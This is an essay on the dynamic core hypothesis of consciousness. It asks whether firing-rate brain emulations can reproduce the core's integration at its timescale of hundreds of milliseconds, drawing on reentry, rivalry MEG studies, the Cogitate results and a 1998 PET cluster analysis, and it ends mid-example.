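# The Timescale of the Dynamic Core and Whether Firing Rates Can Reproduce It

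## The dynamic core and what a firing-rate emulation leaves out

The dynamic core hypothesis is a theory about which part of the brain's activity underlies conscious experience. Tononi and Edelman (1998) proposed it in *Consciousness and complexity*, published in *Science*. Edelman had won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on antibodies, and he spent most of his later career studying the brain. In the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist*, his former colleague Seth (2014) recalls his view that brains don't work with "logic and a clock". Edelman emphasized the huge number of two-way connections between brain regions. Tononi later developed integrated information theory, a better-known account of consciousness that uses several of the same ideas.

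The two of them started from introspection, as Sarasso, Casali and colleagues recount in *Consciousness and complexity* (2021), a review that reuses the 1998 title. A conscious scene is unified: nobody experiences the left half of a room separately from the right half. Each scene also differs from a vast number of others that the same person could have had instead. Edelman and Tononi argued that the neural process underneath must have both features. Lundervold (2010), in *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics*, sets out the resulting hypothesis, which has two parts:

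1. Neurons contribute directly to experience only when they belong to a functional cluster, spread across the brain, that becomes highly integrated in hundreds of milliseconds.
2. That cluster must also be highly differentiated, meaning that it has a very large repertoire of distinct activity patterns.

A functional cluster is a set of elements whose activities depend on one another much more than on the rest of the system. Integration is a statistical measure of how much elements constrain each other, and it is zero when they vary independently. The dynamic core is the large, highly integrated functional cluster present at a given time. In Lundervold's summary, its membership can change from moment to moment and cut across the usual anatomical boundaries, and it settles on each of its global patterns in less than a second.

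Neither integration nor variety is enough on its own. During a generalized seizure or deep sleep, large areas of cortex fire in step, so activity is highly integrated, but the patterns are stereotyped and the person is unconscious. Sarasso and colleagues point out that a recording can also look rich and varied because it comes from many independent generators, which do not form one conscious system. The hypothesis also makes predictions about anatomy. Parts of the thalamocortical system (the cortex together with the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain) have the dense mutual connections to support a core, while the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, do not.

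Nothing in the two parts refers to individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. That matters to anyone who wants to build a brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to behave as it does. Simulating every spike is expensive. A firing-rate emulation is cheaper: its state variables are firing rates, and one number can stand in for a thousand neurons. Lundervold describes a model of this kind, which descends from the work of Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan. In its simplest form, with no outside input and no ceiling on activity, the activity *u* of location *i* changes over a short time step Δt like this:

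*u*ᵢ(t + Δt) = (1 − αΔt) *u*ᵢ(t) + Δt Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ(t) + noise

In a firing-rate emulation, activity decays at a rate α, and each location *j* raises or lowers activity at location *i* according to the strength *W*ᵢⱼ of the connection between them. The emulation has no spikes. If statistical dependences among groups are all that identifies a core, the emulation could plausibly have one. But real brains produce those dependences with spikes, and it isn't obvious how much of the spikes' timing is needed to produce them.

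### Neuronal groups and reentry

The theory's basic unit is usually the neuronal group, a local population of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, describe how spontaneous and sensory activity forms these groups by shaping the synapses within each cortical neighbourhood until the neurons there are densely interlinked. The brain ends up with large repertoires of groups, and groups with quite different wiring can do the same job. This slightly favours the rate modeller, because a theory built from groups does not obviously depend on what each neuron in a group is doing.

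Groups become integrated through reentry, the ongoing two-way signalling between neuronal populations along reciprocal connections. Lundervold's wording of the first part of the hypothesis gives a time for integration but no mechanism. Sarasso and colleagues list rapid reentrant interactions among the properties that Edelman and Tononi thought necessary.

Edelman worked hard to distinguish reentry from feedback, which engineers may take to be the same thing. A thermostat, the standard example of feedback, compares room temperature with a set point and sends the difference back along a fixed path to correct the heating. Reentry runs in both directions at once along many parallel paths, without a set point or error signal, and what its signals mean depends on what the animal has learned. Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (2 of 6)*, a forum post that quotes at length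 from Edelman and Tononi's book *A Universe of Consciousness*, notes that both reentry and feedback can be local, within a single map of the sensory world, or global, across whole regions.

In Edelman and Gally's definition, which is the most exact, reentry occurs when two localized populations of excitatory neurons simultaneously stimulate each other. No two individual neurons have to connect in both directions. Neuron *a* in one area can excite neuron *b* in another, while *b*'s neighbour excites *a*'s neighbour. The definition sets no condition on the timing of spikes, because "simultaneously" applies to the two directions of stimulation and sets no limit in milliseconds. If we take the definition literally, two locations in the equation above with positive *W*ᵢⱼ and *W*ⱼᵢ have the right structure.

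But Edelman and Gally also repeatedly credit reentry with synchronizing distant areas. They write that mutual exchange of spikes produces oscillations, and that synchronous activity among reentrantly linked groups can bind the features of a scene. *A Universe of Consciousness*, in the passages Fehlinger quotes, makes the same connection through a simulation. The simulated system had to pick out a red cross from a field that also contained a red square and a green cross, so it needed both colour and shape. It succeeded because reentry between its maps set up short-term correlations and synchrony among widely separated groups, and these tied the colour to the shape.

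Reentry can be defined without spike timing, but the standard account of what it achieves relies on synchrony. One way to reconcile the two is to treat integration as what the core needs and synchrony as something that reentry happens to produce in brains. Edelman and Gally's discussion of anaesthesia partly supports this view. Propofol imposes widespread synchrony on the slow oscillations of the cortex and thalamus, and one explanation they cite is that consciousness is lost because areas locked together can no longer do different things. Synchrony is therefore not sufficient for consciousness, but this leaves open whether some more selective kind is necessary.

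It also matters which timescale "synchrony" refers to. Edelman and Gally discuss both blood-oxygen levels that rise and fall together every few seconds and the much faster oscillations in electrical recordings. They also sketch a mechanism that could synchronize oscillations between two sites, in which reentrant fibres end mainly on inhibitory neurons, so a burst at one site briefly silences the other. A modeller could probably capture this oscillation without knowing which neuron fired when, but would lose it completely by averaging activity over too long a time.

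### Two meanings of "firing rate"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* notes that neuroscientists studying a single neuron usually care more about its spike rate, the number of spikes per unit of time, than about the individual spikes. It adds that the rate is only one of many neural properties that might be relevant. It is still an open question which of them best explains consciousness.

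Measuring a firing rate "per unit of time" requires choosing how long that unit is. In a made-up example, each neuron in a group of six fires exactly once during a period of 100 milliseconds (ms). The table gives the millisecond of each neuron's spike under three arrangements.

| Neuron | Scattered | Volleys in blocks | Volleys interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 | 20 | 70 |
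| 3 | 91 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 55 | 70 | 20 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The windowed rate is the number of spikes in a window of tens or hundreds of milliseconds, divided by the length of the window. Here every neuron in every column fires one spike in a tenth of a second, a rate of 10 spikes per second. An emulation that kept only this rate would represent every column identically, and would lose the volleys in which half the group fires at once.

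A firing rate can show the volleys if the time step is shortened to 1 ms. The instantaneous population rate is the fraction of the group that fires in each step. In the scattered arrangement, it never rises above one sixth. In both volley arrangements, it jumps to one half at 20 ms, drops to zero, and jumps to one half again at 70 ms. Half the group firing in one millisecond is equivalent to 500 spikes per second per neuron, fifty times the average over the window.

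The instantaneous population rate doesn't show which neurons fire. It is the same at every time step for the block and interleaved arrangements, although different neurons fire together in them. Suppose a cell elsewhere in the brain receives input only from neurons 1 and 2, and needs both of their spikes within a few milliseconds in order to fire. It fires in the block arrangement but not in the interleaved one, where the two spikes arrive 50 ms apart. If connections in the brain are often this selective, a group's rate is too coarse a summary even at 1 ms, but the loss may hardly matter if a receiving group samples the sending group more or less at random.

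Six neurons are far too few for a neuronal group, but the peaks are easier to see in a group of realistic size. If 1,000 neurons fire independently at 10 spikes per second, each millisecond contains ten spikes, give or take three, so a volley of a hundred would stand out clearly.

The ambiguity carries over to spike synchrony, which means that spikes of different neurons fall within a few milliseconds of each other more often than their rates predict. Six neurons make fifteen pairs. If each neuron's spike fell at random within the 100 ms, the expected number of pairs sharing a millisecond would be 0.15. Both volley arrangements have six such pairs, 40 times as many as the windowed rates predict. But the instantaneous population rate already puts half the spikes at 20 ms and half at 70 ms. If the six neurons were assigned at random to those two moments, the expected number of shared pairs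 would be 7.5, so there is no excess. Two people who agree about every spike in a recording could therefore disagree about whether it contains synchrony or just a brief, very high rate, depending on which rate they use.

For the same reason, knowing that an emulation is "rate-coded" isn't enough to judge it. We also need to know its temporal grain, the length of the time step at which its states are defined. The equation above doesn't specify this, since *u* could be a slow average or something much faster. In a simulation by Gustavo Deco and colleagues that Lundervold describes, a rate model of this family represented each of 40 brain regions, and the building blocks oscillated at about 40 cycles per second, or one cycle every 25 ms. A 100 ms average would reduce four of these cycles to one number.

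### Computing, reproducing and realizing a core

To ask whether a firing-rate emulation "has" a dynamic core is to run three questions together:

- Can someone compute the core's measures, such as integration, from firing rates?
- Can a model made of firing rates reproduce the interactions among groups that those measures pick up?
- Would a machine running such a model realize a core, or only describe one?

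Computing the measures is the least demanding, because they apply to any set of fluctuating quantities, but the result depends on the time resolution. Suppose group A fires one volley in every 100 ms window, at an unpredictable moment in the first 90 ms, and group B always responds with its own volley 5 ms later. The groups are tightly coupled, but each emits the same number of spikes in every window, so their windowed rates are constant and show no statistical dependence. Measurements at 1 ms resolution that allow for the delay reveal the coupling.

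Firing rates can be enough to compute a measure of the dynamic core without being enough to reproduce the core itself. If the rates of every group in a waking brain were recorded and played back, every measure that depends only on those rates would come out exactly as it did for the brain. But no group in the recording acts on any other. Setting group A to zero during playback would not change group B, whereas in the brain it would. Sarasso and colleagues raise the same problem for real recordings, in which two regions can rise and fall together because a third drives both, creating a false appearance of integration. The safest test is to disturb one part of the system and see what happens elsewhere. Tononi's later measure of integrated information includes such disturbances in its definition, while the neural complexity measure of the 1998 theory uses only statistical dependence.

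A firing-rate emulation does better than a file because its variables change one another, but it could still get the interactions wrong. For example, B might respond to A in the brain only when A's spikes arrive in volleys, while the emulation couples B to A's windowed rate. The emulation may match the brain well as long as A's volleys and rate rise and fall together. If a drug scatters A's spikes in time without changing their number, B stops firing in the brain but keeps firing in the emulation. Coupling B to A's instantaneous population rate could avoid this particular mistake.

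Even if an emulation makes no such mistakes, whether it realizes a core is a separate question. Edelman wrote in 2003 that "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane" (quoted in context in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes*, 2009). He was explaining why no scientific description of seeing red can give its reader the experience of red. The remark can't settle the question by itself, because he wasn't discussing a running emulation, which, unlike a theory on paper, has states that cause its later states. In the same article, though, he identified the core's neural activity as what has causal effects, and a computer has no neural activity in the ordinary sense. Someone could accept that an emulation reproduces every interaction among the groups and still deny that it has a core. It is also possible to hold that an emulation that gets the brain's interactions wrong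 has a core, though not the one it was meant to copy.

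## How long integration takes, and what that says about spike timing

Edelman and Tononi took the figure of "hundreds of milliseconds" mostly from psychology. *Functional Clustering* (Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues, including Edelman, 1998) calls a few hundred milliseconds the "cognitively crucial" timescale. Its only citation for the figure is Arthur Blumenthal's *The Process of Cognition*, a 1977 review of experiments on the timing of mental processes. Such experiments time what people perceive, report or do. They can show that a mental process takes a few tenths of a second, but not how precisely neurons have to fire during it.

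### Where the hundreds of milliseconds come from

One well-known result of this kind is the psychological refractory period. When two stimuli follow each other quickly and each requires a decision, people respond late to the second, as if the first decision had to finish before the next could start. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) write that people eventually perceive the second stimulus, but it stays nonconscious during the delay.

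In the attentional blink, someone who has just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images often misses a second target completely if it appears within about 400 ms. Dehaene (2026) points out in his lecture slides that consciously seeing the first target is enough to cause the blink, even if no task is attached to it.

Both effects suggest that a conscious perception occupies some part of the brain for several hundred milliseconds. That fits equally well with a theory in which each person has one dynamic core at a time and with Dehaene's own theory, in which a "global workspace" broadcasts one item at a time to the rest of the brain.

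Electrical recordings suggest a similar interval. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2008) reviews studies of the attentional blink in which the brain's responses to seen and missed targets were the same until around 270 ms.

Tononi has also cited the experiments of Benjamin Libet, who stimulated the touch area of the cortex in awake patients during brain surgery. *Timing of Conscious Experience*, a review of this research, reports that it often took a train of pulses lasting about 500 ms to produce a conscious sensation. Libet suspected that people feel an ordinary touch on the skin only after a similarly long period of cortical activity.

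Much of Libet's half-second may simply be the time that a weak current needs to get neurons firing. *Brain stimulation and conscious experience* describes recordings from neurons under a stimulating electrode in anaesthetized cats. Strong currents activated the neurons within milliseconds. Currents close to the threshold produced sustained activity only after 350–500 ms, and they inhibited some neurons for several hundred milliseconds first. The half-second is therefore poor evidence for how long a conscious sensation takes once the neurons are firing.

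None of these intervals directly measures how long neuronal groups take to become integrated. The 270 ms is a delay before two recordings differ, the blink is a gap between two perceptions, and Libet's figure is the length of a stimulus. A simulation comes closer to measuring integration time, but only in a simulated brain. In the model that had to pick out a red cross, groups spread over nine visual areas took at least 80 ms to settle into a shared pattern of firing, which then lasted several hundred milliseconds.

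Brief activity may also matter more than these figures suggest. Tononi and Koch discuss experiments on masking, in which a second image makes a first one invisible. The mask works best when it starts or stops at the moment the target does, which is when neurons in the primary visual cortex fire short bursts. If the mask suppresses the bursts, the person doesn't see the target. To reconcile this with the longer timescale, Tononi and Koch suggest that the bursts may matter because they are good at activating areas further along, which may then need to keep firing. They cite a finding that a masked face is more visible when face-selective neurons in the temporal lobe fire for longer.

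A modeller would need a short time step to capture such bursts, even if the areas further along fire for much longer.

### A boundary that depends on the timescale

In the theory, the timescale also determines where the core ends. Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues concede that over a long enough time, all elements of the brain are probably connected to some degree. But within a few hundred milliseconds, only some regions may interact quickly and strongly enough to form a functional cluster.

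Suppose that groups A and B can influence each other in 20 ms, while signals from either of them take two seconds to affect group C because the route is long and indirect. Over 200 ms, A and B depend on each other, but C is independent of both. Over a minute, all three depend on one another. The wiring is the same, but the boundary between C and the other two groups exists only on the shorter timescale. We therefore can't say which groups are in the core without specifying how long they have to interact.

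Without the figure of "hundreds of milliseconds", the theory would have no reason to leave out parts of the brain that affect the core slowly. Tononi and colleagues also suggest that slower conduction along nerve fibres could make a cluster collapse, even if every connection remained. They base this on simulations of the thalamocortical system in which clusters form abruptly once interactions are strong enough.

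Integration also takes a minimum amount of time. A tenth of a millisecond after a disturbance in one half of the brain, no effect has reached the other half, so nothing has been integrated. After a hundred milliseconds, different disturbances can have produced different effects. After several seconds, the brain's state no longer depends much on which disturbance occurred. Tononi and Koch use similar considerations to estimate that integrated information peaks over periods of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They leave open whether the elements are single neurons or minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons running through the depth of the cortex.

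Gustavo Deco, Josephine Cruzat and Morten Kringelbach looked for the best timescale more directly in *Brain songs framework used for discovering the relevant timescale of the human brain* (2019). Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes too slowly to reveal what happens within a second, so they fitted a model of the whole brain to MRI data and used it to generate activity millisecond by millisecond. They divided that activity into bins of various lengths and measured how rich the brain's repertoire of patterns was at each length. Their measures of entropy and of hierarchy among regions both peaked at around 200 ms, at rest and during tasks.

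The model represented the average activity of populations of neurons in each region, without spikes, and its patterns were still richest at about the timescale that psychologists had found by other means. This seems to support firing-rate emulations, but an experiment without spikes can't show what would be lost by leaving them out. The 200 ms figure is also the bin length that worked best for analysing the model's output. The model itself ran on much shorter steps, and nobody showed that it would produce the same patterns with 200 ms steps.

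### Five exchanges in 200 milliseconds

Even if integration takes hundreds of milliseconds, a model of it may still need to include much faster events, as a simple loop shows.

Neuronal groups A and B excite each other. A signal takes 10 ms to travel between them in either direction, and each group takes 10 ms to respond. A round trip takes 40 ms, so 200 ms is enough for five.

These numbers are illustrative, but they aren't far from what experiments suggest. Tononi and Koch write that people can categorize a picture, for example by whether it contains an animal, after activity sweeps through the visual areas in as little as 150 ms, which leaves about 10 ms for each stage. They also report an experiment by Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh on signals that travel back towards the start of this pathway. A magnetic pulse over V5, an area that responds to motion, made people see a moving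 flash of light. If a second, weaker pulse hit the primary visual cortex 5–45 ms later, people often saw no flash, or saw one that didn't move. Pascual-Leone and Walsh concluded that the second pulse disrupted the primary visual cortex just as the return signal from V5 was arriving.

Two versions of the loop can take exactly the same time and differ in how much precision they need:

- In the first, B responds only if at least 100 spikes from A arrive within 2 ms of one another.
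- In the second, B adds up all the spikes that arrive over 10 ms and responds in proportion to the total.

If A sends 150 spikes in a tight volley, both versions complete five exchanges in 200 ms. If A instead spreads the same 150 spikes evenly over 10 ms, any 2 ms stretch contains only 30, so in the first version B doesn't respond and the exchange never starts. In the second version, B responds as strongly as before.

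We therefore can't infer from the duration of the whole process how precise its steps must be. Downloading a film and running a bath can both take ten minutes, but the download depends on electronics that keep time to a tiny fraction of a second, while the bath needs only the right amount of water. We also can't infer from the 10 ms steps that the brain needs millisecond precision, since the second version of the loop has steps of the same length and doesn't need it.

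The loop limits how coarse an emulation can be. A 100 ms time step would contain two and a half round trips, so A's signal and B's reply would look simultaneous, and the reply couldn't change what A did next. The step has to be shorter than 20 ms to separate a signal from a reply that comes 20 ms later. A coarser emulation might still end up in the right state after 200 ms, but only if its builder had worked out the result of the exchanges and entered it by hand. The exchanges themselves, which the theory calls reentry, wouldn't happen in the model.

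Short steps are also a much bigger problem for the firing rate of a single neuron than for the average rate of a group. A neuron that fires 50 times per second produces half a spike, on average, in 10 ms, which is too few for the next stage to estimate its rate. A group of 1,000 such neurons produces about 500 spikes in the same 10 ms, which is enough to estimate the group's average rate.

If conduction were slower and each journey took 20 ms instead of 10 ms, a round trip would last 60 ms and only three complete exchanges would fit into 200 ms. This could explain why slower conduction might break up a cluster, as Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues suggest. An emulation could reproduce this effect with ordinary firing rates, provided that it included the delays.

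### Flickering images and coherence

Edelman and Tononi's group at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego also ran experiments on people, using binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different image, the viewer usually perceives only one at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. The images don't change, so differences in brain activity between one perception and the next are more likely to be related to awareness.

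The researchers made each image flicker at its own rate, between about 7 and 12 times per second, so that they could tell which activity belonged to which image. Activity that follows an image's flicker carries a "frequency tag" for that image. Tononi, Ramesh Srinivasan, D. Patrick Russell and Edelman published a first study with this method in 1998, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

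The following year, the same team published *Increased Synchronization of Neuromagnetic Responses during Conscious Perception* (Srinivasan, Russell and colleagues, 1999). They showed a flickering red vertical grating to one eye and a flickering blue horizontal grating to the other, and recorded from 148 sensors around the head while people reported which grating they saw. When someone perceived a grating, the power at its flicker frequency typically rose at multiple sensors. The sensors with statistically significant changes included some over the visual areas at the back of the head and others over the temporal and frontal cortex.

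To find out whether distant areas were also working more closely together, Srinivasan and colleagues measured coherence between widely separated sensors. In its usual form, the coherence between sensors A and B at frequency *f* is:

*C*(*f*) = |*S*_AB(*f*)|² / (*S*_A(*f*) *S*_B(*f*))

*S*_A and *S*_B are the power at each sensor, and *S*_AB is the cross-spectrum, which is large when the two signals keep the same phase relationship from one stretch of recording to the next. Coherence ranges from zero, for signals with no consistent relationship, to one. It rose markedly when people perceived the grating, both within and between hemispheres.

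Distant areas varied together more closely when a stimulus was conscious, as the dynamic core hypothesis predicts. This is weaker evidence that the areas interacted more strongly, because the same flickering image drives both. Suppose each sensor picks up a response to the flicker with power *S*, plus independent noise with power *N*. The coherence is then (*S*/(*S* + *N*))². If awareness doubles the response from *S* = *N* to *S* = 2*N*, coherence rises from 0.25 to 0.44 without any change in how the areas affect each other. The observed increase may not have arisen this way, but coherence alone can't rule it out.

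Readers may also infer more about spike timing from the word "synchronization" in the paper's title than the recordings can support. Each MEG sensor sums the activity of very many neurons. At 10 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 100 ms, and a population can produce a strong rhythm even if its spikes are spread over tens of milliseconds in every cycle.

Millisecond timing matters little to a rhythm like this. Shifting every spike by a random amount with standard deviation σ would multiply the average size of a rhythm of frequency *f* by exp(−2π²*f*²σ²). With shifts of 5 ms, a 10 Hz rhythm keeps 95% of its size, while a 40 Hz rhythm keeps only 45%. Srinivasan and colleagues could therefore have obtained nearly the same recordings from a brain without millisecond coordination.

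The phase of a 10 Hz rhythm can still be precise. A phase difference of 10 degrees corresponds to a delay of 2.8 ms, which a researcher can detect with enough data. But this is the delay between two population waves, and the individual spikes in each wave can be much more scattered. A firing-rate emulation could reproduce such waves if it followed population rates in steps of about 10 ms.

The studies also provide little evidence about what happens over hundreds of milliseconds. Separating two flicker frequencies 1 Hz apart takes about a second of recording, and estimating coherence reliably takes longer. In a later MEG study of rivalry with tagged images, *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* (Bock, Fesi and colleagues, 2019), the ten subjects saw each image for an average of 1.2–4.0 seconds at a time. If a core lasts about 200 ms, that is long enough for six to 20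 cores. Coherence estimated over the whole period averages across them and can't show how any single core formed.

### Faster rhythms and the Cogitate test

Fast coordination is more likely to appear in gamma rhythms, at roughly 30–70 Hz. In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) found that switches between images in binocular rivalry coincided with bursts of gamma synchrony between regions. The bursts recurred at the rate of the slower theta rhythm, about 4–8 Hz. Doesburg and colleagues propose that each burst is a discrete moment of experience, after which the group of synchronized regions dissolves and forms again. A theta cycle lasts 125–250 ms and a gamma cycle only 14–33 ms, so this would be a slow process built from much faster steps, as in the loop.

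Tononi and Koch describe a similar result from Lucia Melloni and colleagues, who compared words that people consciously saw with masked words that they processed but didn't see. The two conditions first differed in the timing of gamma rhythms. About 180 ms after a visible word appeared, the rhythms synchronized across many regions for around 100 ms. The strength of the rhythms didn't differ until later.

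A firing-rate emulation could still capture these rhythms if its time step were short enough. A population rate computed in 5 ms steps would preserve about 94% of the amplitude of a 40 Hz rhythm.

It is also unclear how closely gamma synchrony is tied to consciousness. Tononi and Koch note that researchers have found it in practically every brain region examined, including some that probably don't contribute directly to experience. In rats, one kind of gamma synchrony even increased as the animals lost the reflex that turns them upright, a rough sign of losing consciousness. Like the effects of propofol, this suggests that synchrony isn't enough for consciousness, though Tononi and Koch think it may still be necessary, at least in mammals. They also doubt that synchrony makes an experience unified, because pure darkness is still an experience even though it has no separate features to bind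 together.

The largest test so far came from the Cogitate Consortium, which published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature* in 2025. Alex Lepauvre, one of its researchers, described the project to The Transmitter (2025) as an adversarial collaboration between the two theories. In such a project, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. The consortium studied 256 people, using functional MRI, MEG and electrodes inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy. The participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

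Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as the person saw the image. The consortium didn't find this. It found synchronization between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what the image showed, which was closer to what workspace theory predicted. But activity in the occipital and lateral temporal cortex lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory had predicted.

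This result gives mild support to the view that spikes aren't needed, because the activity of local populations tracked how long the experience lasted and synchrony between areas at the back of the brain didn't. But the experiment tested Tononi's later theory. The dynamic core hypothesis doesn't require the same areas to stay synchronized for a second or more, and it allows the core's membership to change within a fraction of that time. The negative result for synchrony is also less secure than a positive one would have been, because surgeons place electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them, so some synchronized areas may not have been recorded. Like the rivalry studies, the experiment also relied on signals that combine the activity of many neurons, so it couldn't show whether individual spikes were coordinated to the millisecond.

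## Measuring the core in one-minute brain scans

Tononi and colleagues tested their definition of a functional cluster on brain scans that each took a minute, hundreds of times as long as a core is supposed to last. They could use such slow data because the theory's measures apply to any quantities that vary, including blood flow.

### The formulas

All the measures start from entropy, which is a measure of unpredictability. If a system has several possible states and state *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy is:

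*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two separate fair coins have a total of 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much two things, A and B, depend on each other:

*MI*(A; B) = *H*(A) + *H*(B) − *H*(A, B)

If coin B always lands the same way as coin A, the pair has 1 bit of entropy, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the coins are independent, their mutual information is zero.

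Integration does the same for any number of elements. For a system X with elements *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

*I*(X) = Σᵢ *H*(*x*ᵢ) − *H*(X)

To find a functional cluster, Tononi and colleagues compare the dependence inside a subset S with the dependence between S and everything else. The ratio is the cluster index:

*CI*(S) = *I*(S) / *MI*(S; X − S)

An index near 1 means the elements of S interact with the rest of the system about as much as with one another. An index far above 1 means S is a functional cluster.

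None of these formulas measures differentiation. For that, Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman introduced neural complexity in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). It is high when small subsets of a system are nearly independent but large subsets are strongly dependent. For a system with *n* elements:

*C*ₙ(X) = Σₖ [(*k*/*n*) *I*(X) − ⟨*I*⟩ₖ], for *k* from 1 to *n* − 1

Here ⟨*I*⟩ₖ is the average integration of all subsets with *k* elements. If integration grew in proportion to subset size, a subset with half the elements would have half the total integration. Neural complexity adds up, over all subset sizes, how far the actual average falls below this proportional value.

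Each extra element doubles the number of subsets, so researchers often use an approximation that only compares single elements with the rest:

*C*(X) = Σᵢ *MI*(*x*ᵢ; X − *x*ᵢ) − *I*(X)

The hard part is usually estimating the entropies, because this requires the probability of every joint state of the system. Tononi and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that their data followed a multidimensional Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. Under that assumption, the correlations between pairs of elements are all that matters:

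*I*(X) = −0.5 ln|CORR(X)|

|CORR(X)| is the determinant of the table of correlations. It equals 1 if every pair is uncorrelated, and it falls towards zero as the elements become more dependent.

If every pair among three neuronal groups has a correlation of 0.5, the determinant is 1 − 3(0.5)² + 2(0.5)³ = 0.5, so the integration is 0.347 nats. Any two of the groups have a determinant of 0.75 and an integration of 0.144 nats. The difference, 0.203 nats, is the mutual information between one group and the other two. The approximate complexity is 3 × 0.203 − 0.347 = 0.262 nats. The full formula gives 0.203 nats for the same groups, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

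Every pair in this example has a cluster index of 0.144/0.203, or 0.71, although the system is uniform. Subsets of different sizes have different indices even when there are no clusters. Tononi and colleagues therefore divided the integration and the mutual information by their average values in a homogeneous system, which has the same size and total integration but equal correlations between all elements. With that correction, every pair here has an index of 1.

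Neural complexity is supposed to be low both when elements are completely independent and when they are completely dependent. In the example, though, raising all the correlations from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the Gaussian approximation of complexity from 0.262 to 1.08 nats, because continuous variables that nearly coincide can share an unlimited amount of information. Anyone who found a higher complexity in an emulation than in a brain would need to check that the emulation wasn't simply more synchronized.

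The formulas don't specify what *x*ᵢ is. *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal* computed integration and complexity from individual spikes, giving each neuron a 1 or a 0 in every millisecond. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* applied neural complexity to functional MRI signals. Complexity was highest while people watched a film, lower for a scrambled version of the film, and lowest for television noise. The same definitions apply to a one-millisecond bin and to a one-minute scan, which is 60,000 times as long.

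The choice of variable and the length of the spike-counting window can still change the answer. But units make no difference to the Gaussian formula, because converting spikes per second to spikes per minute changes the variances but not the correlations.

### Forty scans per group

Tononi and colleagues analysed positron emission tomography (PET) scans that tracked blood flow using a radioactive form of oxygen. Eight participants had chronic schizophrenia and were stable on medication. The other eight were controls of the same sex and similar age.

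Each person had five scans while doing simple tasks. In one, they pressed a mouse button on the side an arrow pointed to. In two others, they judged whether a written noun contained the letter "a", and in the last two, whether the noun named something living. An ordinary analysis of brain activity had found no differences between patients and controls, so the scans were a good test of whether an analysis of interactions could find any.

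Each group had eight people scanned five times, which gave 40 values for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The researchers subtracted each person's own average from these values, so that permanent differences between people wouldn't look like interactions between regions. With so few scans, they couldn't analyse more than about 35 voxels at a time.

They chose two sets of voxels:

- The first set contained 25 voxels where blood flow differed most between tasks.
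- The second contained 11 voxels, picked from 270 because they looked likely to reveal a boundary. Six were in the left hemisphere, in a region running from the parietal lobe through the temporal lobe to the prefrontal cortex. The other five were in the right occipital and right prefrontal cortex and in the primary visual cortex.

The researchers generated 1,000 artificial homogeneous systems to find out which cluster indices were higher than chance would produce. They had also tested the method on a simulated system of 11 elements with a built-in cluster of six. It identified the six, with a cluster index of 47.

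Among the 25 voxels, no subset stood out in either group. This can mean that the voxels barely interact or that they all belong to one larger cluster. In the controls, the average absolute correlation was 0.32, and Tononi and colleagues concluded that all 25 voxels were part of the same cluster. Among the 11 voxels, the controls had a clear boundary between the six in the left hemisphere and the other five. The patients had no such boundary, because small but consistent correlations linked the two sets.

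The researchers then ranked the 25 voxels by how much mutual information each shared with the rest. To compare the groups, they shuffled people between them 500 times and checked how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. Left premotor cortex (P = 0.006) and a right parietal region (P = 0.034) were more central to the cluster in controls. The difference was in the same direction for two visual regions (P = 0.055 and 0.06), while a left frontal region was more central in patients (P = 0.074).

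This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. Tononi and colleagues write that the premotor result would survive a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a P value by the number of comparisons. But correcting for 25 comparisons would raise the P value from 0.006 to 0.15. Medication could also explain some of the difference. The boundary in the controls is weak evidence too, because the researchers chose the 11 voxels hoping to find one, and they describe that part of the analysis as only a demonstration.

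A more basic problem with treating these clusters as dynamic cores is that, as Tononi and colleagues point out, the variance in their data came from differences among subjects and conditions. To see how regions exchange signals in real time, they would have needed to measure variation within one person doing one task, much faster than PET allows.

The correlations may therefore reflect the tasks more than any interaction. Two unconnected regions would have a positive integration if both received more blood when someone read a word than when they looked at an arrow. The 25 voxels are especially open to this explanation because the researchers chose voxels whose blood flow changed with the task. Tononi and colleagues warn that statistical dependence isn't causal interaction.

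The PET study is good evidence that researchers can compute the core's measures without recording spikes, but much weaker evidence that they measured a core.

### Two clusters with no correlations

The PET analysis also relied on the Gaussian shortcut, and Tononi and colleagues give an example in which the shortcut would fail completely. The example has six units, each either on or off. Units 1, 2, 4 and 5 switch at random, like four fair coins. Unit 3 is on when exactly one of units 1 and 2 is on, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). Unit 6 follows the same rule for units 4 and 5.

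The six units are built as two unconnected clusters of three. Yet no two units are correlated, even within a cluster. If unit 1 is on, for instance, unit 3 is still equally likely to be on or off, because its state also depends on unit 2. Predicting any unit requires knowing both of the others in its cluster.

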